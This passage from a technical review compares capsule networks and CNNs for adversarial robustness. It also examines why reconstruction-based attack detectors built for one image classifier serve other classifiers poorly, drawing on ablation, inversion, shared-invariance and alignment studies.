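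The researchers attribute much of the difference between the two capsule networks on CIFAR-10 to accuracy, since an image that a network already misclassifies needs no attack. Their figures suggest this effect is small. With nearly all the weight on reconstruction error, the patch "fooled" the first capsule network on only 4.8% of images, although that network misclassifies 32% of clean images. The success rate therefore appears to count only images that are classified as the attacker's chosen class, which happens in few ordinary misclassifications.

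Random variation in the search for patches is a bigger problem. When Deng and colleagues raised the weight on the reconstruction error from 0.5 to 1 against the CNN on CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate rose from 30.4% to 44.7%, even though more weight should make the classifier harder to fool. If two neighbouring settings can differ by 14 points in the wrong direction, the improved capsule network's 6-point lead over the CNN could easily be luck.

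### Which parts of a capsule network help

A capsule network differs from an ordinary CNN in several ways, so even a reliable advantage wouldn't show that the capsules themselves are responsible. Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021), in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, list five differences: the matrices that produce votes, dynamic routing, the squashing function, the margin loss and the class-conditional reconstruction loss. They changed one at a time and measured the effect on performance with distorted digits and with pairs of overlapping digits. They left out adversarial attacks because they thought the contest between attacks and defences made firm conclusions difficult.

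This table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from including each component. For distorted digits, the starting point is a simplified capsule network without routing whose capsules use the same matrices. For overlapping digits, it is the full network.

| Component | Distorted digits | Overlapping digits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate vote matrices for each capsule | −13.1 | +6.8 |
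| Dynamic routing | −3.5 | +3.2 |
| Squashing function | +13.1 | +6.0 |
| Margin loss | −1.1 | +2.1 |
| Class-conditional reconstruction | +0.1 | +3.1 |

Squashing was the only component that helped substantially in both tests. Routing, which gives capsule networks their theoretical appeal, improved results on overlapping digits but worsened them on distorted ones. Reconstruction helped with overlapping digits, but an unmasked decoder helped almost exactly as much.

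Gu and colleagues also re-examined the 2017 comparison on distorted digits, in which the capsule network scored 79% and the CNN 66%. The CNN's filters were 5 by 5 pixels, while the capsule network's were 9 by 9. With 5 by 5 filters, the capsule network scored only 70%. A CNN with the capsule network's two convolutional layers, followed by a layer that averages each feature over all positions, scored 94% with fewer than half the parameters. The early evidence that capsules handle distortion better therefore came mostly from comparing them with a weak baseline.

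Their third test is closer to what the detector needs. It measures how compactly a representation stores a property such as the digit's position. They shifted or rotated a digit by different amounts and recorded how much each number in the correct class's vector varied. The score is zero if all the numbers vary equally and highest if only one varies. For vertical shifts, the scores were:

| Network | Score |
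| --- | --- |
| CNN with an unmasked decoder | 0.0009 |
| CNN with a masked decoder | 0.0032 |
| CNN with a masked decoder and squashing | 0.3192 |
| Capsule network | 0.0464 |

Masking and squashing both made the representation more compact. The CNN with both features is equivalent to the capsule network without routing, so comparing it with the full capsule network shows that routing made the representation less compact. The scores for rotation, scaling and the other distortions follow much the same order. The maximum score for sixteen numbers, using natural logarithms, is 2.77, so even the most compact of these representations spreads the information widely. Compactness may make reconstructions easier to interpret, but that doesn't mean it makes attacks easier to detect.

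*RobCaps* has the most direct evidence on how routing affects attacks. Marchisio and colleagues trained DeepCaps with three rounds of routing and again with one. On MNIST, the Carlini-Wagner attack fooled the three-round version 86.8% of the time and the one-round version 74.0%. If repeated routing had been hiding useful gradients, removing it should have made the attack more successful, though the attack ran for at most ten iterations. Under PGD, the three-round version held up slightly better on MNIST and lost accuracy more slowly on CIFAR-10, which could mean real resistance or hidden gradients. Marchisio and colleagues conclude that routing contributes little, which is reasonable given such mixed results.

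Gu (2022) makes the stronger claim that dynamic routing can harm robustness, in the doctoral thesis *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models*. The evidence supports this well for distorted digits but is too mixed to support it for attacks.

A CNN with a masked decoder and squashing differs from the capsule network only in routing, so attacking it would test whether the capsule detector needs routing. Gu and colleagues trained such a CNN but didn't attack it. If it detected R-PGD attacks as well as CapsNet does, engineers could build the detector from ordinary convolutional layers, without routing.

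## Why reconstructions from one classifier serve others poorly

A detector built without routing would still need its own decoder, because each decoder is trained to reconstruct images from one classifier's representation. Suppose classifier A has a trained decoder and classifier B, trained on the same images, has none. Feeding B's representation to A's decoder would probably fail, because the numbers in B's representation mean something different from those in A's. Reconstructing the image from A's representation and classifying the result with B may also fail, because A may have discarded information that B needs.

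### The same classifier in different coordinates

A capsule network can change its pose vectors completely without changing a single prediction. For each class $j$, choose a rotation matrix $Q_j$ of 16 by 16 numbers, and replace every vote matrix $W_{ij}$ with $Q_j W_{ij}$. Every vote for class $j$ is now rotated by $Q_j$. In the first round of routing the coupling coefficients are all equal, so the weighted sum $s_j$ rotates in the same way. Squashing changes only a vector's length, so the pose vector becomes $Q_j v_j$. The agreement between a vote and the pose vector is

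$$(Q_j \hat{u}_{j|i}) \cdot (Q_j v_j) = \hat{u}_{j|i}^{\top} Q_j^{\top} Q_j v_j = \hat{u}_{j|i} \cdot v_j,$$

the same as before. The next round therefore starts from the same coupling coefficients, and the argument repeats. All the pose vectors keep their lengths, so the rotated network gives the same class scores as the original for every possible image.

But the old decoder now receives $Q_c v_c$ instead of $v_c$ for the winning class $c$. A new decoder with first-layer weights $W_1^{(c)} Q_c^{\top}$ would undo the rotation and draw the same images as before. The rotated network and its new decoder have the same margin loss and reconstruction loss as the original pair, so the training objective doesn't favour either pair. The random starting weights largely determine which one training produces. The Adam optimiser, which Qin and colleagues used, isn't completely neutral between rotations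 because it scales each weight's updates separately, but it doesn't make a given coordinate represent the same thing in every training run.

Suppose a pose vector has only two numbers, for stroke thickness and slant, and one network outputs (0.8, 0.4) for a digit. A second network, identical except that its pose vectors are rotated by a quarter turn, outputs (−0.4, 0.8) for the same digit. Both vectors have a length of 0.89, so the class score is the same. But given the second vector, the first network's decoder would reconstruct the digit with thin strokes and a strong slant instead of thick strokes and a slight slant.

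Classifiers can disagree in many more ways when each pose vector has sixteen numbers. A rotation in sixteen dimensions has 120 free parameters, so separate rotations for ten classes have 1,200. A random rotation usually leaves a vector roughly at right angles to its old direction, which moves a vector of length 0.9 by about $0.9 \times \sqrt{2} = 1.27$. By comparison, Sabour and colleagues changed the width or skew of a digit by moving its pose vector no more than 0.25.

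The old decoder might still produce a 6, since the position of the nonzero block identifies the class. But the output would probably be a different 6 from the one in the input, or a shape unlike any digit. Clean images would then have large reconstruction errors, and the detector would flag most of them at the old threshold. Resetting the threshold on B's clean images would bring the false positive rate back to 5%, but the errors of many attacked images would then fall below it too.

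Convolutional networks can also produce the same class scores from different activations. In CNN+CR, the score of a class is the sum of the activations in its group, so reordering the units in a group, together with their incoming weights, leaves every score unchanged. In the earlier two-class example, a clean 6 gave the activations (2.0, 0.5, 1.5). A reordered network could output (0.5, 1.5, 2.0), which also adds up to 4.0 but is a Euclidean distance of 1.87 from the original activations. A group of sixteen units has about 21 trillion possible orderings.

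This argument proves that a decoder swap can fail even between classifiers that always agree, but it doesn't show how badly a swap would fail between two classifiers from separate training runs. Qin and colleagues trained each detector's decoder with its own classifier and didn't swap decoders in their main experiments. The claim that these decoders transfer poorly is therefore an inference.

Training a new decoder for B avoids the coordinate problem without requiring changes to B's weights. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained such decoders for an existing ImageNet classifier. They recovered a photograph's colours and rough contours from the higher layers, and even from the predicted class probabilities. This is another reason to mask the losing classes in a detector, since class probabilities can reveal so much about the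 picture.

### What one classifier discards

Even an ideal decoder can't recover information that is missing from the representation. Suppose that an image has just two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which vary independently around zero with the same variance $\sigma^2$. Classifier A keeps only the sum $a = x_1 + x_2$, and classifier B keeps only the difference $b = x_1 - x_2$. The best linear reconstruction of $x_1$ from $a$ multiplies it by

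$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_1, a)}{\mathrm{Var}(a)} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{2},$$

and the same holds for $x_2$. A's decoder therefore outputs $(a/2,\ a/2)$.

For the input (3, 1), A computes 4 and its decoder outputs (2, 2), from which A also computes 4. B computes 2 from the original but 0 from the reconstruction. B computes 0 from every image that A's decoder produces, since the two pixels are always equal. Likewise, B's decoder outputs (1, −1), from which A computes 0 instead of 4.

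The choice of decoder doesn't explain the poor transfer, since no other linear decoder has a smaller average squared error. If the pixels are normally distributed, no decoder of any kind has a smaller one.

Most pairs of classifiers probably overlap more than this. A third classifier, C, that keeps only $x_1$ would compute 2 from A's reconstruction instead of 3. Across many images, A's sum accounts for half the variance of $x_1$, so A's reconstructions would be less precise for C but still useful.

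Real classifiers discard far more than one number in two. The MNIST capsule network reduces 784 pixels to the 16 numbers of the winning capsule. Around almost any image, there are therefore at least 768 independent directions in which a tiny change to the pixels leaves those 16 numbers almost unchanged. The decoder has to fill in the image along those directions, usually with what was typical in training. If B is sensitive to some of them, an error there can change B's classification.

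A's complete detector, with its own classifier and decoder, can't protect B either. If an attacker alters a 6 so that B classifies it as a 1 but A still classifies it correctly, A's decoder draws a 6, the reconstruction error is small, and the detector accepts the image. The error measures how well the image matches A's prediction, regardless of what B predicts. Comparing the two classifiers' labels would catch this attack, but that requires no reconstruction.

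### Recovering images from a deep network

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, measured how much of a photograph each layer of a CNN retains. They had no trained decoder. Given the representation $\Phi(x_0)$ of a photograph, they started from random noise and used gradient descent to look for an image with nearly the same representation:

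$$x^* = \arg\min_x \frac{\lVert \Phi(x) - \Phi(x_0) \rVert_2^2}{\lVert \Phi(x_0) \rVert_2^2} + \mathcal{R}(x).$$

The term $\mathcal{R}$ penalises extreme pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which photographs mostly lack. This search is called representation inversion.

They inverted all 20 layers of a close copy of AlexNet, using 100 ImageNet photographs that the network hadn't trained on. They measured error as the distance between the representations of the original and recovered images, expressed as a percentage of the average distance between the representations of two different photographs. At the last layer, which holds 1,000 class scores, the average error was only 8.5%.

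To people, the images recovered from that layer looked much less like the originals. The first few layers gave almost exact copies, and the other convolutional layers gave recognisable but increasingly fuzzy ones. The fully connected layers gave arrangements of parts similar to those in the photograph. For example, the image recovered from a photograph of a flamingo showed several flamingos, or pieces of them, at different positions and sizes. Repeated searches from the same representation also gave visibly different pictures, although the network's representations of them were nearly identical.

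When Mahendran and Vedaldi made the smoothness penalty a hundred times weaker, the error at the last layer fell to 5.3%, but the images barely resembled photographs. A close match in one network's representation is therefore poor evidence that an image will look right to a person. They compared the images only with the representation of the network they had inverted, so their work doesn't show how a second classifier would classify them.

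### Showing the recovered images to a second network

Two networks can seem more alike than they are when researchers compare them on ordinary photographs. If one network recognises dogs by their fur and another by their ears, their representations will still be correlated, because most photographs of dogs show both features.

Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, used inversion to separate such features. Inversion starts from a photograph of another class, called the seed, and changes it until the first network represents it almost like the target photograph. If the target shows a dog and the first network uses only fur, inversion need not add ears. A second network that relies on ears will fail to represent the altered image as a dog.

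On these images, Jones and colleagues found much less similarity between architectures than researchers had commonly assumed, but the similarity increased as the networks became more adversarially robust. *A better index of similarity*, a post on Haydn Jones's website, claims more broadly that as one architecture becomes more robust, it becomes more similar to every other architecture, robust or not. The paper also reports that the overlap between robust and ordinary networks is asymmetric, so it may matter which of the two the image comes from.

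*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (Nanda et al., 2022) studies the closely related question of whether two networks share the same invariances. An invariance is a change to the input that leaves a network's representation the same. In the two-pixel example, changing (3, 1) to (2, 2) is an invariance for A but not for B. Nanda and colleagues take images that one network represents almost identically and check whether a second network does too.

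Researchers trained 16 networks on CIFAR-10, using two ResNet and two VGG designs, all standard CNNs. From each of two random starting points, they trained every design once with ordinary training and once with adversarial training. ResNets shared most of their invariances with other ResNets trained in the same way, but fewer if only one of the two had adversarial training. When both networks had adversarial training, even ResNets and VGG networks shared many invariances.

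The classes used in training also matter. Nanda and colleagues compared a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The two networks shared invariances mainly in their early layers and almost none in the last layers, where a reconstruction detector gets its input. Adversarial training increased the sharing at every layer. However, networks made similarly robust by different training methods shared only a moderate number of invariances, so robustness alone doesn't determine what a network ignores.

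In perception research, inputs that differ physically but that a given system treats as the same are called metamers. For example, (3, 1) and (2, 2) are metamers for A. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc et al., 2023) extended the idea from human perception to artificial networks. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) reports that this work found that networks can recognise metamers made from the early layers of another network with the same architecture, and that adversarial training improves this. Metamers from early layers should transfer best if those layers keep nearly all the information in the image, as they do in Mahendran and Vedaldi's network.

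Klabunde and colleagues also retested the idea that robust networks converge on the same representation. They used ImageNet, a 100-class subset of it, and CIFAR-10, with networks trained to resist perturbations of various sizes, with Euclidean norms up to 3 on ImageNet and 1 on CIFAR-10. They compared each pair of networks twice, first on images inverted from one network and then on images inverted from the other. They also added three similarity measures to the one Jones and colleagues used.

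On inverted images, similarity increased with robustness on all three datasets. On ordinary photographs, representations became more similar with robustness on full ImageNet, but on the other two datasets only one of the four measures showed a significant relation. Robust networks also agreed with each other on the labels of ordinary photographs less often than standard networks did.

Klabunde and colleagues traced much of this disagreement to the final layer, which turns the representation into class scores. When they replaced it with a newly trained linear layer, the robust networks agreed more often than the original robust networks or the standard ones, but became less accurate and lost some robustness. Disagreement about labels affects class-conditional reconstruction because the decoder's output depends on the predicted label. If A classifies a picture as a shirt and B classifies it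 as a T-shirt, their decoders should produce different garments, even if their representations are very similar.

### Why adversarial training makes the images transfer

Klabunde and colleagues' inverted images help explain the effect of robustness. Those from standard networks look almost exactly like the seed photograph, even though the network represents them like the target. Each is in effect an adversarial image for the network it came from, and a second network will probably still represent it like the seed. Images from robust networks contain recognisable parts of the target. When the target was a fish, the search added fins and the fish's texture, but not the dark background.

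A simplified calculation shows what may be happening. Suppose that network A computes a single number, $w_A \cdot x$, and that the search has to raise it by $\Delta$. The smallest perturbation that does so is

$$\delta = \frac{\Delta}{\lVert w_A \rVert^2}\, w_A, \qquad \lVert \delta \rVert = \frac{\Delta}{\lVert w_A \rVert}.$$

If B's weights have the same length as A's and lie at an angle $\vartheta$ to them, the perturbation raises B's number by $\Delta \cos\vartheta$.

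If $\Delta$ is 10 and $\lVert w_A \rVert$ is 20, a perturbation of size 0.5 is enough to fool A, and it may be invisible. Photographs contain many faint patterns that help to predict the class, and two ordinary networks can rely on different ones, so $\cos\vartheta$ can be small. If it is 0.1 and $\lVert w_B \rVert$ is also 20, the same perturbation raises B's number by only 1, so the image hardly transfers.

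An attack of Euclidean size 0.5 can change A's number by $0.5 \times 20 = 10$. Adversarial training penalizes such sensitivity. Suppose it reduces $\lVert w_A \rVert$ to 2. The same attack then changes the number by only 1, and a change of 10 requires a perturbation of size 5, which people are likely to see. The network also has to rely on patterns that differ strongly between classes, such as outlines and large textures. There are fewer of these, so two robust networks are more likely to use the same ones. If that raises $\cos\vartheta$ to 0.8, the perturbation of size 5 raises B's number by 8.

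Real networks aren't linear, so this is only a sketch, though it fits both the printed images and the measured similarities. Adversarial training also usually lowers accuracy on clean images, and it would remove one advantage of the capsule detector, which is that it can be trained without attacked images. These inversion experiments also don't show that two robust capsule networks would share as many invariances as two robust CNNs.

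### Defences that copy the image itself

Some defences do produce images that help classifiers they weren't designed for. In *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2019) trained an autoencoder placed in front of a fixed MNIST classifier. At each step they attacked the combined system with PGD, then adjusted the autoencoder so that the classifier gave the correct label. They later used the trained autoencoder with four other classifiers without further training.

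The table gives the accuracy of each combination in per cent. The white-box attacks target the autoencoder and classifier together, and PGD may change each pixel by up to 0.3.

| Classifier behind the autoencoder | No attack | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The CNN used in training | 99.1 | 94.8 | 82.7 |
| Second CNN | 98.1 | 90.7 | 76.9 |
| Third CNN | 96.8 | 88.2 | 71.7 |
| Fourth CNN | 96.5 | 90.9 | 77.9 |
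| Fully connected network | 79.7 | 71.8 | 50.2 |

Without the autoencoder, PGD reduced the first CNN's accuracy to 1.6%. The autoencoder gave the other three CNNs most of the same protection, with accuracy under PGD only 4 to 7 percentage points lower than that of the CNN used in training.

The fully connected network did much worse, but the attack explains little of the difference, because the network was only 79.7% accurate even on clean digits. When Li and colleagues trained a second autoencoder with three of the CNNs at once, the same network reached 95.0% on clean digits. At least 15 points of its earlier loss must therefore have come from copies that suited one CNN but not a different kind of network. Under PGD, the second autoencoder raised the network's accuracy from 71.8% to 85.4%.

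On MNIST, Li and colleagues gave no weight to the training loss term that makes the output resemble the input. The first autoencoder could have produced any picture that its CNN classified correctly, so it is surprising that its output worked so well for the other CNNs. But MNIST is an easy case, and they left tests of transfer on CIFAR-10 to future work.

In *Delving into Deep Image Prior for Adversarial Defense*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2021) reconstruct each attacked image with an untrained network, which they train to turn fixed random noise into that one image. The network tends to reproduce the natural content first and the adversarial noise later, so the classifier's label may change from one intermediate output to the next. Ding and colleagues find the points where the label changes, move the images there slightly further from the attacked image, and average the results.

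In one experiment, Ding and colleagues used Inception-V3 to find these points and gave the reconstructed CIFAR-10 images to ResNet-50, another CNN. ResNet-50 classified 81% of them correctly after a PGD attack. When ResNet-50 was used both to find the points and to classify the images, it got between 83.1% and 87.5% right, depending on the size of the perturbation. Changing classifiers therefore lowered accuracy by somewhere between 2 and 6.5 points. The comparison is rough, because they don't give the perturbation size for the transfer experiment or say which network the attacker targeted.

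Both defences start from the pixels, so they can preserve information that a particular classifier discards. For the input (3, 1), a good copy might be (2.9, 1.1), from which A computes 4.0 and B computes 1.8. Pixels also have the same meaning for every classifier, so the defences don't have to translate between arbitrary coordinates.

But the reconstruction error of such a copy can't be used to check the classifier's label, whereas a class-conditional decoder's error can. That decoder receives only the information A encodes for the predicted class, so its images are also less useful to B.

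### Aligning one representation with another

If two representations differ only by a rotation, an engineer can estimate that rotation and undo it. For each class, the engineer passes the same clean images $x_i$ through both classifiers and looks for the matrix that best turns B's pose vectors into A's:

$$Q^* = \arg\min_{Q^\top Q = I} \sum_i \lVert Q\, v_B(x_i) - v_A(x_i) \rVert_2^2.$$

This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution $Q^*$. MNIST has about 6,000 training images per digit, more than enough to fit a rotation with 120 free parameters. If B is a rotated copy of A, then A's decoder works as well on $Q^* v_B$ as on A's own vectors.

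Klabunde and colleagues use the smallest distance left after such an alignment as one of their four similarity measures. All four ignore rotation, reflection, overall scale and shifts, so two networks can have a perfect similarity score even when directly swapping their decoders fails.

More flexible maps can join networks that differ by more than a rotation. Model stitching connects the lower layers of one trained network to the upper layers of another through a simple learned transformation. Klabunde and colleagues cite several studies in which the joined network lost little accuracy. This is good evidence that separately trained networks hold compatible information about the class.

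Reconstructing a digit takes more information than classifying it. Choosing among ten equally likely digits takes only 3.3 bits, while redrawing one also requires its slant, thickness and position. A stitched network could classify almost perfectly even if the first network had discarded those details. B's decoder would then receive the right class with an average pose, and would draw a typical 6 instead of the one in the picture.

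Alignment fails in the two-pixel example because A's sum is uncorrelated with B's difference, so the best linear map from $a$ to $b$ always outputs 0. B's decoder then outputs (0, 0) for every input. For the input (3, 1), the error is $\sqrt{10} = 3.16$, compared with 1.41 for A's decoder using A's own code and 2.83 for B's decoder using B's own code. If the pixels are normally distributed, the sum and the difference are independent, so a nonlinear map wouldn't help either.

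Alignment could also fail under attack, even if it works well on clean images. The engineer fits the map to clean digits, but an attacked 6 classified as a 1 may produce a pose vector unlike that of any clean 1. The map was not fitted to such vectors, so the reconstruction error after translation could be larger or smaller than the original detector's.

A small experiment on MNIST would show how much of this applies to capsule detectors. Researchers could train two capsule networks from different random starting weights, each with its own decoder, and then swap the decoders. If a rotation fitted between the two networks' capsule outputs brought the reconstruction errors on clean digits back to normal, the representations would differ mainly in their coordinates. If a flexible map did much better than the rotation, the representations would hold similar information in a more complicated arrangement.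 If some error remained even with a new decoder trained on the second network, that would suggest the second network had discarded information. Researchers could then repeat the swap between a capsule network and CNN+CR, using both clean digits and R-PGD attacks, to test the claim on the detectors themselves.
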